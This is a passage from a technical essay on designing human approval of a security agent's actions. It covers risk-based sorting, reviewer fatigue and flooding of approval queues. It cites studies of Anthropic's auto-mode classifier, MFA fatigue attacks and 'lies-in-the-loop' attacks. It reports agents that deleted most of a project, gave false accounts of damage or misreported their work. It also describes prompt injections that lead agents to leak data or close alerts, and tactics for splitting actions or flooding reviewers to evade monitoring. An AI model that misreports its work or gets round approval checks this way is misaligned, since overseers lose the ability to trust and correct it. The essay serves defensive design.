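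*Reach* is how many people, machines and services the action affects, and how important they are. *Human-in-the-Loop vs Human-on-the-Loop*, by the security vendor ReliaQuest, gives two borderline cases. Locking an executive's account takes the same command as locking anyone else's but can do more damage. Closing public access to a cloud storage folder is a routine repair unless a live service depends on the folder.

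*Uncertainty* is the likelihood that the action is based on a mistake. It is lower when two independent logs identify the same laptop. The agent's confidence is a poor guide to it, because false evidence can also make an agent confident.

ReliaQuest combines the first two properties as "Risk X Reversibility", presumably meaning the difficulty of reversing an action, since otherwise the product would rise as the action became easier to undo. But multiplying lets a good score on one property offset a bad score on another. For example, disconnecting every laptop in the company is easy to reverse, but a person should still review the request first. It is safer to require review whenever any one of the three properties is bad enough.

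| Action | Main consideration | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Searching logs | Changes nothing, if the agent has no access to secrets | Automatic |
| Isolating one employee's laptop | Quick to reverse and affects one person | Sampled |
| Locking an executive's account | Quick to reverse but has a wider effect | Always reviewed |
| Isolating a laptop that the logs identify inconsistently | High uncertainty | Always reviewed |
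| Wiping a server | Hard to reverse | Always reviewed |
| Disabling the system that handles all logins | Affects the whole company | Always reviewed |
| Switching off logging | No legitimate reason for the agent to do it | Forbidden |

Official guidance calls for human involvement in the riskiest actions. The Australian Signals Directorate lists system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records as actions that need a person. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency tells government agencies to enable human intervention for irreversible or high-risk actions. Neither agency sets a threshold, so a SOC still has to decide, for example, how many laptops can be isolated before the action counts as high-risk.

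Organizations agree less about small, reversible changes. In *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, Amazon Web Services lets read operations run automatically but suggests, as a baseline, that one reviewer approve even low-risk changes. ReliaQuest would let the agent block a known malicious domain or quarantine a confirmed phishing email and have people watch the results. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests having several agents approve actions when the stakes are moderate, and adding a person when they are high.

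AWS also warns against relying on a language model to sort requests by risk if the model reads the untrusted content in the request, because an attacker's text could cause it to label the request low-risk. AWS recommends using fixed rules to decide, with a model's assessment as an optional input.

An experiment with no attacker also supports this caution. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a language model label software tools by what they could do, then simulated a ban on each kind of action. The bans failed to stop 14% of the tools they should have covered. When Yan ran the model ten times on each of ten deliberately difficult tools, the action labels for five of them varied between runs.

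### Sorting the worked example

The company's 300 daily reads run automatically, and all 20 hard-to-reverse actions go to a reviewer. The workflow software also sends reviewers a random 10% of the 80 easily reversed actions, which adds eight requests. Reviewers receive 28 requests a day, well within the 50 they can examine properly. Under the AWS baseline, they would receive 100.

The sample shows how often the agent is wrong, but it cannot protect the company from a particular bad isolation, because nine out of ten run without a person seeing them. If one isolation a day were mistaken, 20 working days would produce 20 mistakes. The sample would contain two of them on average, with a 12% chance of containing none. The choice must be random and outside the agent's control, or the sample will be a poor guide to the other 72 isolations.

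Malware can spread while an isolation sampled for review waits for approval. A company worried about this could isolate the laptop first and have the reviewer check the decision immediately afterwards, which takes the same amount of work.

### How an automated reviewer filters requests

Software can check the isolations that no person reviews. The best-documented example is auto mode, the classifier that caught many more dangerous commands than Anthropic's paid testers did.

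According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reads and searches run without going through the classifier, as do edits inside the user's project, which the user can check later through version control. The classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. When a user turns on auto mode, Claude Code drops standing permissions that would let the agent run arbitrary commands, because these would let the most damaging commands skip the classifier.

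The classifier receives the user's messages and the exact actions the agent proposes. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. Anthropic also withholds what the agent's tools return, because a web page or file may contain a prompt injection. Separate software scans that material before the agent reads it and adds a warning if the material looks like an attack.

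Withholding information from the classifier can make an action harder to judge. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's name in a search result or made it up.

A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the classifier considers the same information again and reasons step by step before it decides. Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions:

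| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 from employees' work) | Real overreach missed (52 actions) | Invented data leaks missed (1,000 actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but misses more of the dangerous actions. The 17% miss rate is about nine out of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic drew the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The test therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

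When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user what to do, or ends the session if no user is available. Claude Code therefore alerts the user to repeated blocks, but not to a single doubtful action that the classifier allowed.

A SOC that copied this design would have to replace the user's stated task, which Claude Code's classifier compares with the agent's actions. In a SOC, an alert often starts the agent, and the alert may contain an attacker's words. The company's written response policy is probably the best substitute. Anthropic tried a version of the classifier that received only the agent's actions, without the user's task. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

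A SOC could also send everything the fast filter flags to a person. If Anthropic's error rates held in the worked example, the filter would flag about six of the 72 unsampled isolations each day, bringing the daily total to 34 requests. This would be an improvement only if reviewers judged those six better than the second stage would, and the testers' results give little reason to assume they would.

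### Whether the automated reviewer shares the agent's weaknesses

Claude Code's agent and its classifier are both Claude models, and similar models may make the same mistakes. If they do, the classifier adds less protection than readers would expect from its error rate.

Anthropic's account partly supports this objection. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented to it. An overeager agent makes a similar error when it treats a vague request as permission for a drastic action. Yan also cites a stress test in which automated permission systems missed some overreach when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous.

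A similar model may still make different mistakes if it receives different information. Anthropic found that the classifier got worse at catching overreach when it also received the agent's messages and the tools' results. But a hijacked agent still chooses the action the classifier judges, and that action may look like something the user wanted.

Fixed rules work better for actions that someone has foreseen. A rule that sends every server wipe to a reviewer applies no matter how plausible the wipe looks. A human second check does not guarantee independence either, since Anthropic's testers did worse on commands that the classifier had allowed.

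A SOC can limit the damage from weaknesses that the automated reviewer shares with the agent by letting the reviewer add requests to the approval queue but never remove one that the fixed rules put there. If the reviewer then makes the same mistake as the agent, a mistaken isolation may go ahead, but a server wipe will still need a person's approval because the fixed rules require it.

### Yan's test of standing rules

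Fixed rules need someone to write them, and Yan tested whether ordinary users could do this for an agent that handled their email, travel, purchases and personal data. In the study, 113 people in the United States without professional software backgrounds each supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of those actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass.

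One group approved or refused every action. A second group had an automated reviewer, which allowed eight actions and passed ten to the participant. The third group chose a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Users' own standing rules |
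|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about such an action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The standing rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was 20 percentage points lower than with approval of every action and 14.5 points lower than with automated review. Only the first difference remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants in all three groups felt they had a high degree of control.

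The rules had little effect because participants mostly put off the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 actions that went beyond the task and ran under the rules, participants approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically. "Never" would have been the best choice for private information, since every action in that category went beyond the task, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

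Choosing "ask" explains why the rules failed to help, but not why this group did worse than people who had no rules. If they had refused prompts as often as the group asked to approve every action, they would have blocked about 61%. Instead, when asked, they approved each of the seven actions more often than that group did, and the study cannot show why. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel they had already been careful.

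The automated reviewer referred all seven of these actions to the participant, so each one that ran in that group ran because a person approved it. Seven of the group's ten prompts concerned actions beyond the task, compared with seven of 18 in the group that approved everything. This much higher share did not make people more likely to refuse, although an 11-minute session is too short to show much approval fatigue.

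The blocking rates only roughly measure how often participants caught unwanted actions, because an action beyond the task can still be welcome. Most participants, for example, were happy for the agent to call the airport and confirm a flight. Nobody's money or data was at risk, and none of the participants was reviewing security actions. Late in recruitment, Yan added participants to the standing-rules group only, but found a similar gap in the original randomised sample.

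A SOC should choose "ask" deliberately. If a team marks every difficult action for review, it postpones the decision to a moment when the reviewer will have less time to think.

### When users switch approval off

Yan's participants had to answer the prompts, but many users of real agents can turn them off. The 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 products. They include 158 cases of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks, and 83 weaknesses without demonstrated harm.

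Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had turned on a setting, often called "YOLO mode", that lets the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt left out information the user needed to decide, such as the hidden code that a routine command would run. Some reports involved both. Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive, uninformative prompts drive people to approve everything, because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

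This explanation is plausible, but public reports cannot show how often it applies. People report disasters but rarely post about sessions where they turned approval off and nothing went wrong. Prompts were also not always the reason people turned protections off. One user turned off deletion protection because it stopped the agent from removing duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

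The "automatic" category depends on people noticing mistakes and being able to reverse them. In the reports where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was permanent. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in another 11%. A SOC should therefore check automatic actions against its own logs rather than rely on the agent to report mistakes. It should also stop individual reviewers from switching approval off, even if the prompts become tiresome.

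### Fewer decisions or different ones

ReliaQuest argues that a SOC should ask people for approval less often, because automation only moves the bottleneck if analysts must sign off on every action. It would keep approval for severe, irreversible actions and have people monitor the rest, which is how the platform it sells works. It concedes that this approach requires confidence in the AI's accuracy and explanations, which a SOC may not have when it first installs an agent.

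Reviewers' catch rate falls over long sessions, which supports asking them for approval less often. Yan's results suggest that this won't be enough, because people who received fewer and more relevant prompts still approved nearly half of the actions that went beyond the task. Reviewers who see only the hardest cases also get less practice at ordinary ones, the problem Bainbridge described in 1983.

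Others would change the work so that the reviewer can decide more easily and a mistake does less harm. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The agent can inspect the effects of each command and undo them. The user reviews the final changes together and gets a prompt during the work only when the agent tries to access something sensitive.

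In 11 tests with hidden harmful side effects, agents using YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the agent thought the changes fit its goal, but the user still had to decide whether to accept them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as before, with fewer interruptions. Yan suggests a simpler change for reversible actions, a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

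This approach has limits too. A tired reviewer can accept a long list of changes as carelessly as a single prompt. Many security actions also can't be held as drafts, since an infected laptop is either on the network or off it. But a SOC can often replace a drastic action with a milder one. It can quarantine an email instead of deleting it, disable an account instead of removing it, and copy a server's disk before wiping it. ReliaQuest says wiping a device before anyone has captured the evidence needs approval. Capturing it first removes part of the danger.

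Suppose copying disks and similar changes made 10 of the worked example's 20 hard-to-reverse actions easy to reverse. Reviewers would then see the remaining 10 and a 10% sample of the other 90, or 19 requests a day instead of 28.

Both camps would require a person to approve irreversible actions. Redesign should come first where possible, because it limits the damage when a reviewer approves the wrong request. Asking for approval less often may leave reviewers more attention for the remaining requests, but it does not otherwise make those requests safer.

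### Dividing a large action into small ones

Anyone who knows which actions need approval can try to carry out a harmful one in a form that doesn't. If isolating a whole department needs approval but isolating one laptop doesn't, isolating 40 laptops separately may cut off the department without anyone reviewing it. An agent can do this without an attacker, just by working through a list. Someone may also split the work among several agents so that each part looks harmless.

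Cumulative limits cap the total effect of automatic actions over a period. The company might allow ten automatic laptop isolations in any hour, with at most three in any one team. Once either limit is reached, the next isolation needs a reviewer's approval, and the request shows the whole series. The count should cover every agent and tool that can isolate a laptop. The company also needs a daily limit, because ten an hour would still allow 240 a day.

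Parts of this idea appear in existing designs and guidance. Anthropic's classifier treats a chain of commands as one action. It also checks work that one agent hands to another, since the second agent would treat the instructions as the user's own. AWS recommends considering how often requests occur when judging their risk. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends rate limits to interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious ones.

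Standing approvals also need limits. A reviewer who tells the system to stop asking about one kind of action has allowed any number of small steps of that kind. AWS advises tying each approval to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and making it revocable. It says systems should not allow blanket approval for a whole type of operation.

A cumulative limit can slow the response to a real outbreak, when the agent may need to isolate dozens of laptops within minutes. An attacker could also trip the limit on purpose, so that every further isolation has to wait for approval. Grouping the waiting isolations into one request helps with both problems, as long as the reviewer can still refuse to isolate individual laptops.

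## Sizing the queue so that it cannot be flooded

Sorting leaves the two reviewers in the worked example with 28 requests on an ordinary day, well under the 50 they can properly examine. An attacker who can set off alerts can push that number up. Hiring more reviewers is a poor solution, because alerts are easy to trigger and analysts are expensive. If an attacker set off 200 extra proposals and a person reviewed every change, the company would need 12 reviewers instead of two.

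### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer whose reliability falls as requests pile up:

r(*l*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *l* − *C*))

Here *l* is the number of requests the reviewer has already handled, *C* is the reviewer's capacity, and r(*l*) is the chance that the reviewer refuses a harmful request at that point. The chance is 100% until the reviewer has handled *C* requests. Each further request lowers it by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the chance is 80% after 35 requests, 60% after 45 and 20% from 65 onwards.

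Sending more requests to this reviewer has two opposite effects. More of the harmful actions reach a person, but the person is more tired when they arrive. If *s* is the share of harmful actions that go to the reviewer, and *R* is the reviewer's average reliability on them, then

share of harmful actions that get through = 1 − *sR*

Sending everything to review raises *s* to 1 but lowers *R*. Suppose one of the company's two reviewers is off sick and the other receives all 100 of the day's changes, 10 of them harmful and evenly spread. Average reliability is 56%, so between four and five harmful actions get through. Now suppose fixed rules send the reviewer only the 40 riskiest changes, which include nine of the 10 harmful ones. Average reliability rises to 95%, and only about 1.5 harmful actions get through, including the one that never reached the reviewer.

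This works only because the rules are good at picking out harmful changes. A random 40 would contain four harmful changes on average, and about six of the 10 would get through. If the choice is random, sending more requests always helps in Turan's model, since even an exhausted reviewer catches a fifth of the harmful ones. Sending fewer is safer only when the actions left out are much less likely to be harmful than the ones sent.

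Turan ran the model on 125 actions of a coding agent, such as installing a package or deploying software. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and actions above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer. With a perfect reviewer, the cheapest policy was to send almost everything, because Turan had set the cost of a missed catastrophe at 50 times that of a false alarm. Fatigue changed the answer:

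| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve without testing people, and acknowledges that the result follows directly from that assumption, so these percentages should not be read as forecasts. The labels are also one person's judgement. When Turan had a language model label the same actions in three roles, it labelled 45 of them safe in the cautious role and 87 in the pragmatic one.

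The set of actions also differs from a SOC's queue. Of the 125 actions, 83 count as dangerous, but 52 of those only needed a person's approval, which a careful reviewer might well have given. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes at the start of the day, whereas Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. The model also leaves out rest, so breaks have no effect on the reviewer's performance.

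The argument behind the table rests on much weaker assumptions than the table does. It assumes that the catch rate falls as requests accumulate, which Anthropic's experiment suggests, and that the sorting method beats chance. If both are true, there can be a point beyond which more review makes the company less safe. That point depends on the reviewers and the rules, so each SOC would have to measure it.

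Turan also simulated flooding by placing one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones, with a reviewer whose capacity was 25. When the system sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions gave the attacker a 40% chance of success. When it sent 26%, the attacker had no success until the stream reached about 100 actions. By about 250, the chance had risen to 80%, the maximum in both cases.

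The simulation seems to assume that the malicious action reaches the reviewer in both cases. A system that sends fewer routine actions for review will usually also let more dangerous ones run unseen, so the true advantage is smaller. The simulation also shows a weakness in any percentage limit, since a quarter of a large enough flood of requests is still too many to review.

### Two hundred extra proposals

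Suppose an attacker triggers alerts that lead the company's agent to propose 200 extra laptop isolations in one day, on top of the usual 80 reversible changes and 20 hard-to-reverse ones. Each reviewer's capacity in Turan's formula is 25 in this example.

If a person reviews every change, each reviewer faces 150 requests. Reliability falls to its floor of 0.2 after the 65th request and stays there for the remaining 85. The reviewers would refuse a harmful server wipe 44% of the time if it arrived at a random point in the day, but only 20% if the attacker held it until the afternoon.

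With the 10% sample, the reviewers see 28 of the 280 reversible changes and all 20 of the others. That is 24 requests each, just below their capacity of 25, so in the model they still catch every harmful server wipe that reaches them. Because the sample is random, they will sometimes get slightly more than 25 requests each, but each extra request lowers the share they catch by only two percentage points.

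All of this assumes that reviewers work through every request that arrives. Reviewers who refuse to hurry would examine 50 of the 300 requests and leave the other 250, including genuine ones, for later.

Managers may not notice at first that reviewers are overloaded, because tired reviewers still clear the queue, and faster than before. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents producing more than people can review, and warns that it can set in long before any particular failure. A SOC should therefore track how many requests each reviewer handles in a day and treat a number above capacity as a fault, even if nothing else has gone wrong.

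The company also needs a fixed daily limit on the sample. With 1,000 extra isolations, a 10% sample would be 108 requests, and each reviewer would face 64 requests in total. The 20 hard-to-reverse changes leave room for 30 others, so the workflow software should send at most 30 sampled changes a day, lowering the sampling rate if necessary. It should also spread them over the day, because otherwise an attacker could use up the sample in the morning and act unobserved in the afternoon.

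The requests that always need review have no such ceiling. An attacker who could make the agent propose server wipes would overload the reviewers with a few dozen, which is another reason to keep that class of requests small. If an agent that normally proposes a handful of wipes proposes 40 in one morning, someone should stop the agent before reviewing them.

### A cap on automatic actions

The sample keeps the reviewers from tiring, but about 252 of the 280 reversible actions run without review. The attacker no longer has to get anything approved and can plant signs of infection to make the company's agent disconnect up to 200 of the company's computers. About 180 of those disconnections would go unreviewed.

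An action that is easy to reverse once can be quite hard to reverse many times. At five minutes each, reconnecting 180 laptops takes 15 hours, and the employees who use them can't work normally in the meantime.

Full review can stop more bad actions than sampling. In the model, two overloaded reviewers would still refuse 44% of the false isolations, while a 10% sample could stop at most a tenth of them. Sampling is still the better choice for this company because a wrongly wiped server does far more damage than a wrongly isolated laptop. But it is a good choice only if something else limits the isolations.

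The company's limit of ten automatic isolations an hour, adopted to stop large actions from running in small pieces, also helps against flooding. The usual 80 reversible changes a day average three or four an hour, so the limit leaves room for busy periods. If the attacker's 200 alerts all arrive within an hour, the executor runs ten isolations and holds the rest. A patient attacker could stay under the limit by adding six isolations an hour, or 144 a day. A second cap of 120 reversible changes a day would leave room for only about 40 more than usual.

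The workflow software should raise one alarm about the whole series of held isolations, because a separate request for each would recreate the flood the cap had just stopped. The alarm should include the number of isolations waiting, when the rise began, and which detection rules and machines are involved. The analyst who takes it then only has to decide whether malware is spreading or someone is using false alerts to shut the company down.

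The alarm should go to someone who can investigate, because the flood is evidence about the attacker. If two hundred isolation requests all trace back to one detection rule, the investigator can tell which alert the attacker has learned to trigger, and perhaps from where.

### Repeated sign-in prompts

The best-documented real cases of attackers flooding an approval step involve account sign-ins. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password. In the "push" version, the user taps to approve a prompt on their phone. An attacker who has the password can trigger prompts repeatedly, hoping that the user will eventually approve one.

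This happened at Uber in September 2022. According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), the attacker probably bought a contractor's password on the dark web after malware had infected the contractor's own device. The attacker then tried repeatedly to log in. The contractor received an approval prompt each time and eventually accepted one.

From there the attacker got into several other employees' accounts and gained elevated permissions in tools such as Google's G Suite and Slack. The attacker downloaded internal messages and some information from a tool for managing invoices. Uber's investigation was still under way, but it had found no sign that the attacker had reached the systems that run its apps or the databases that hold sensitive customer information. Uber did not say how many prompts the contractor received or why the contractor accepted the last one.

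The technique remains common. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found repeated prompts in 14% of social-engineering incidents, according to DomainTools, a security company.

Official advice concentrates on *number matching*, in which the user approves a login by typing the number shown on the login screen into their phone. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, explains that users can't approve a request without seeing the login screen, and that every request has a new number, so an attacker gains little by sending hundreds. CISA regards number matching as an interim measure for organisations that cannot yet adopt phishing-resistant sign-in methods.

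An easier version shows a code on each screen and asks the user to tap if they match, but it works much less well. Jubur, Saxena and Reegu (2025), in *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method*, had 65 people complete 24 logins each, some of them fraudulent. Participants approved over 95% of the genuine logins but also about half of the fraudulent ones. Making the code longer made no significant difference.

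People may do even worse without a code. Prakash, Chua and colleagues (2021), in *Countering Concurrent Login Attacks in “Just Tap” Push-based Authentication*, simulated 75 cases in which an attacker logged in at the same moment as the user, so two prompts arrived together. Only 5% of people raised doubts, and most approved both prompts. Neither experiment involved a long series of prompts, so both measure confusion and habit more than fatigue.

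*Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, from the US standards institute NIST, no longer accepts code comparison because users tend to approve without actually comparing the codes. It requires the user to transfer the code instead. NIST also advises a reasonable limit on the number of push notifications since the last successful login, which is effectively a queue limit.

The evidence that typing the number works is weaker than the logic behind it. In *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, Weinert (2022) reports that number matching, together with showing the location and the app, "eliminated" these attacks in studies of Microsoft's customers. Weinert was Microsoft's director of identity security, and the post gives no figures. Weinert also acknowledges that an attacker can still send the user the number through another channel and persuade them to type it.

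Many of these attacks succeed without a flood of requests. Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA* draws on 15,000 push attacks between June 2023 and May 2024. Users accepted 5% of them. Most users who accepted had received one to five requests, and very few had received 20 or more. In the United States, the attacks peaked between 8 and 9 a.m. Eastern time, when people expect to log in. This suggests that attackers succeed more often by sending a prompt when it looks normal than by wearing the user down.

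Attackers can also spread the attempts over many people. According to Weinert, about 1% of users accept a simple request on the first try. If each user decides independently, an attacker who has the passwords of 100 users and sends each of them a single prompt would have a 63% chance that at least one accepts.

### What carries over to an agent's requests

A SOC reviewer has a harder job than a user signing in. Users usually know whether they have just tried to log in, so an unexpected prompt is suspicious however convincing it looks. A reviewer didn't start the agent's action and expects requests all day.

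The time involved also differs greatly. *DuoLungo* (2026), a study of 2,559 people at the University of California, Irvine, found that a push prompt added nearly eight seconds to a login on average. The company's reviewers have about 19 minutes per request. Acceptance rates from sign-in attacks are therefore a poor guide to a SOC's own catch rate.

Number matching doesn't carry over to a SOC either. It works for logins because only whoever started the login sees the number. In a SOC the agent starts the action, and every reviewer who opens the request would see the number. Typing it would prove that the reviewer had opened the request and might slow a reflexive click, but wouldn't require reading any of the evidence.

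The danger of repeated attempts does carry over. The contractor at Uber decided correctly several times before making the one mistake the attacker needed. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of harmful requests, and an agent can resubmit a refused request without limit. If the decisions are again independent, the chance that someone approves it within 20 attempts is 88%, even if no reviewer is tired. A refusal should therefore block the same action until there is new evidence, and the next reviewer should see the earlier refusal.

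Refusals are also useful evidence. CISA advises organisations to investigate prompts that users deny, since a prompt appears only after someone has entered the correct password. Microsoft's software raises an account's risk level when a suspicious login fails to get approval, and organisations can set the software to require a new password automatically. Similarly, when someone refuses a server wipe, the organisation should investigate why the agent proposed it. The agent may have made a mistake, or an attacker may have planted a log entry that will mislead it again.

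Sign-in systems can also shorten a queue without discarding any requests. Microsoft (2023) stopped sending phone notifications for logins that looked risky, such as those from an unfamiliar place. The request still waits inside the app, where a genuine user can find and approve it. Microsoft withheld more than six million notifications this way and says attackers had caused the vast majority, though it doesn't report how often a real user missed one.

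A SOC can also hold requests back without deleting them, but it can't use Microsoft's rule for choosing which ones. That rule holds back suspicious login requests because the user probably doesn't want them, whereas a suspicious alert may be a real attack that the SOC needs to see.

Attackers who can't flood a queue will look for a way around it. Cisco Talos' *Phishing and MFA exploitation* reports that compromises involving devices rose by 178% in 2025, largely because callers tricked administrators into registering the attacker's device as trusted. An attacker with a registered device can approve the prompts without involving the user. The equivalent in a SOC would be getting a new reviewer added to the list.

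### What each defence costs when the alerts are real

Suppose the cap has stopped automatic isolation and 200 isolation proposals are waiting. The company can't tell at first whether they come from false alerts or from malware that has infected 200 laptops. It has to choose its queue rules in advance, and the same rules will apply in both cases.

| Defence | If the alerts are false | If the laptops are infected |
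|---|---|---|
| Grouping duplicates | One refusal stops all 200 isolations | One approval isolates all 200, including any healthy machine in the group |
| Limit per source | Most proposals wait, if they share a source | Most infected laptops stay connected until someone lifts the limit |
| Reserved places for serious requests | Server wipes still get a careful review | Isolations wait while reserved places may stand empty |
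| Refusing when full | Isolations beyond the limit never run | The remaining infected laptops stay connected |

Grouping is the only one of the four measures that doesn't slow the response to a real outbreak. Its weakness is that a reviewer can decide 200 cases with one careless click. An attacker may try to slip a harmful isolation into a group of justified ones, such as one that cuts off the laptop an analyst is using to fight the attack. The software should therefore group only identical actions, list unusual or important machines separately, and let the reviewer exclude machines from a group, and it should never group server wipes.

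The software should also group alerts by features that an attacker can't easily vary. If it groups them by their text, the attacker can change a word in each one to keep them from being grouped. The type of action and the detection rule are harder to disguise.

A limit per source has a similar problem. An attacker can often send traffic from hundreds of outside addresses, so a limit on each address achieves little. The limit works better if it counts requests by something the company controls, such as the detection rule, the internal machine or the agent that made the proposal. But in a real intrusion, the machine that generates the most requests may well be the one the attacker has taken over, and the limit would hold back the requests that matter. Those requests should stay visible in the queue, and an analyst should be able to lift the limit for that machine.

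Sign-in systems provide some evidence for limits of this kind. Cisco Talos lists enforced lockouts and limits on login attempts among the reasons universities were poor targets for repeated-prompt attacks in 2025. It also lists highly varied password and MFA arrangements, so it is unknown how much the limits contributed.

Reviewers need enough attention left for the requests that have reserved places. Moving a server wipe to the front of the queue does little good if the reviewer has already handled 80 isolations that day. In the worked example, each reviewer would take at most 15 lesser requests and keep the other 10 places for hard-to-reverse changes. Some of those places would go unused on days with few such changes. The company could release them towards the end of a shift, when a late flood of server wipes can do less to overload the reviewers.

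Refusing new requests when the queue is full is the bluntest of the four options, and the harm it does depends almost entirely on the action. If the software refuses to wipe a server today, the server can still be wiped tomorrow, and isolating it will usually contain the danger in the meantime. Refusing to isolate an infected laptop, however, gives the malware more time to spread. An attacker who knew the rule could fill the queue before starting the real intrusion, and the software would then refuse to isolate the infected machines.

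The consequences of a wrong decision suggest that this company should handle the two kinds of change differently. Once the cap is reached, the software should group isolations into one request, because wrongly disconnecting 200 laptops would disrupt work for a day, while leaving 200 infected ones connected could do far more harm. Server wipes should keep their reserved places in the queue, and when those run out, the software should refuse further wipe requests until a reviewer has time to read them.

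## Showing the reviewer what will happen

A short queue gives reviewers time to read each request, but careful reading helps little if the request is misleading. In many workflows, the agent writes the description that the reviewer reads. That description is only as trustworthy as everything the agent has read, which in a SOC includes text from attackers.

An agent's account can also be wrong when nobody has tampered with it. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 people use an agent that operates a web browser. In one session, the agent logged that it had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart in the browser held only two.

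Researchers have also shown that attackers can make an approval dialog misdescribe the action being approved, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Lies-in-the-Loop” Attack Undermines AI Safety Dialogs*.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person in the loop is not a meaningful control if they receive the wrong evidence or if the evidence arrives after the damage is done. It lists "an independent basis for judgment" as a requirement of oversight. At an approval step, this means some of the evidence has to reach the reviewer without passing through the agent.

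### A permitted file for a permitted recipient

Even an accurate description can leave out what makes an action harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A prompt injection in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv. The agent then asks for approval to send report.csv to the auditor.

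Every detail in this request is true and looks acceptable. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. To recognize that they should refuse, the reviewer would need to know what went into the file several steps earlier and what the user said at the start.

Hossain and colleagues call this a *cumulative* violation, because a reviewer can recognise it only by relating the request to earlier steps. A *local* violation, such as sending a file to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. Telling reviewers to check recipients more carefully would help with local violations but not cumulative ones.

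The same thing can happen when an agent asks to close an alert. Suppose monitoring shows that a server is sending out unusual amounts of data at night. An intruder who controls the server has left a note on it about a scheduled backup. The agent finds the note and asks to close the alert as routine maintenance. The request is plausible because the note exists and backups often run at night, but the evidence for closing the alert came from the intruder.

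Anyone can reopen a closed alert, but in practice nobody has a reason to until the damage appears. When the only evidence for closing an alert comes from the machine under suspicion, the company should treat the request as highly uncertain and always send it to a reviewer.

An agent may also close an alert because it found no evidence. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning on 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded activity that included an attack. The agents had to search the logs themselves. All five approaches missed at least 40.4% of the 225 alerts from the attack. When the searches returned no records, four of the five dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts.

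An empty result shows only that one search found nothing. The agent may have searched the wrong hour or misspelled the machine's name. A reviewer who reads "no suspicious activity found" can't tell a faulty search from a thorough one unless the request also shows what the agent searched for.

### A record the agent cannot write to

Hossain and colleagues built a system that collects the missing evidence and shows it to the reviewer. It works in four steps:

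1. A recorder captures every tool call that the agent actually makes, with its exact arguments and effects. It ignores the agent's own description of what it did.
2. A tracker notes where each file came from, and updates this history whenever the agent reads, changes or shares something.
3. Before an action with consequences, a monitor works out the combined effect of that action and the earlier steps, and compares it with the user's original restriction.
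4. The review screen and the software that controls execution both use the result.

The design assumes that an attacker can control the documents, emails and tool results that the agent reads, but can't change the restriction, the recorder or the execution control. A SOC that relies on this assumption should run the recorder under an account that the agent cannot use, because otherwise an attacker who controls the agent could edit the record.

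The tracker follows a cautious rule. Let *L(z)* be the set of sources that file *z* descends from. If the agent writes a new file *z′* after reading files *z₁* to *zₖ*, then

*L(z′)* ⊇ *L(z₁)* ∪ … ∪ *L(zₖ)*

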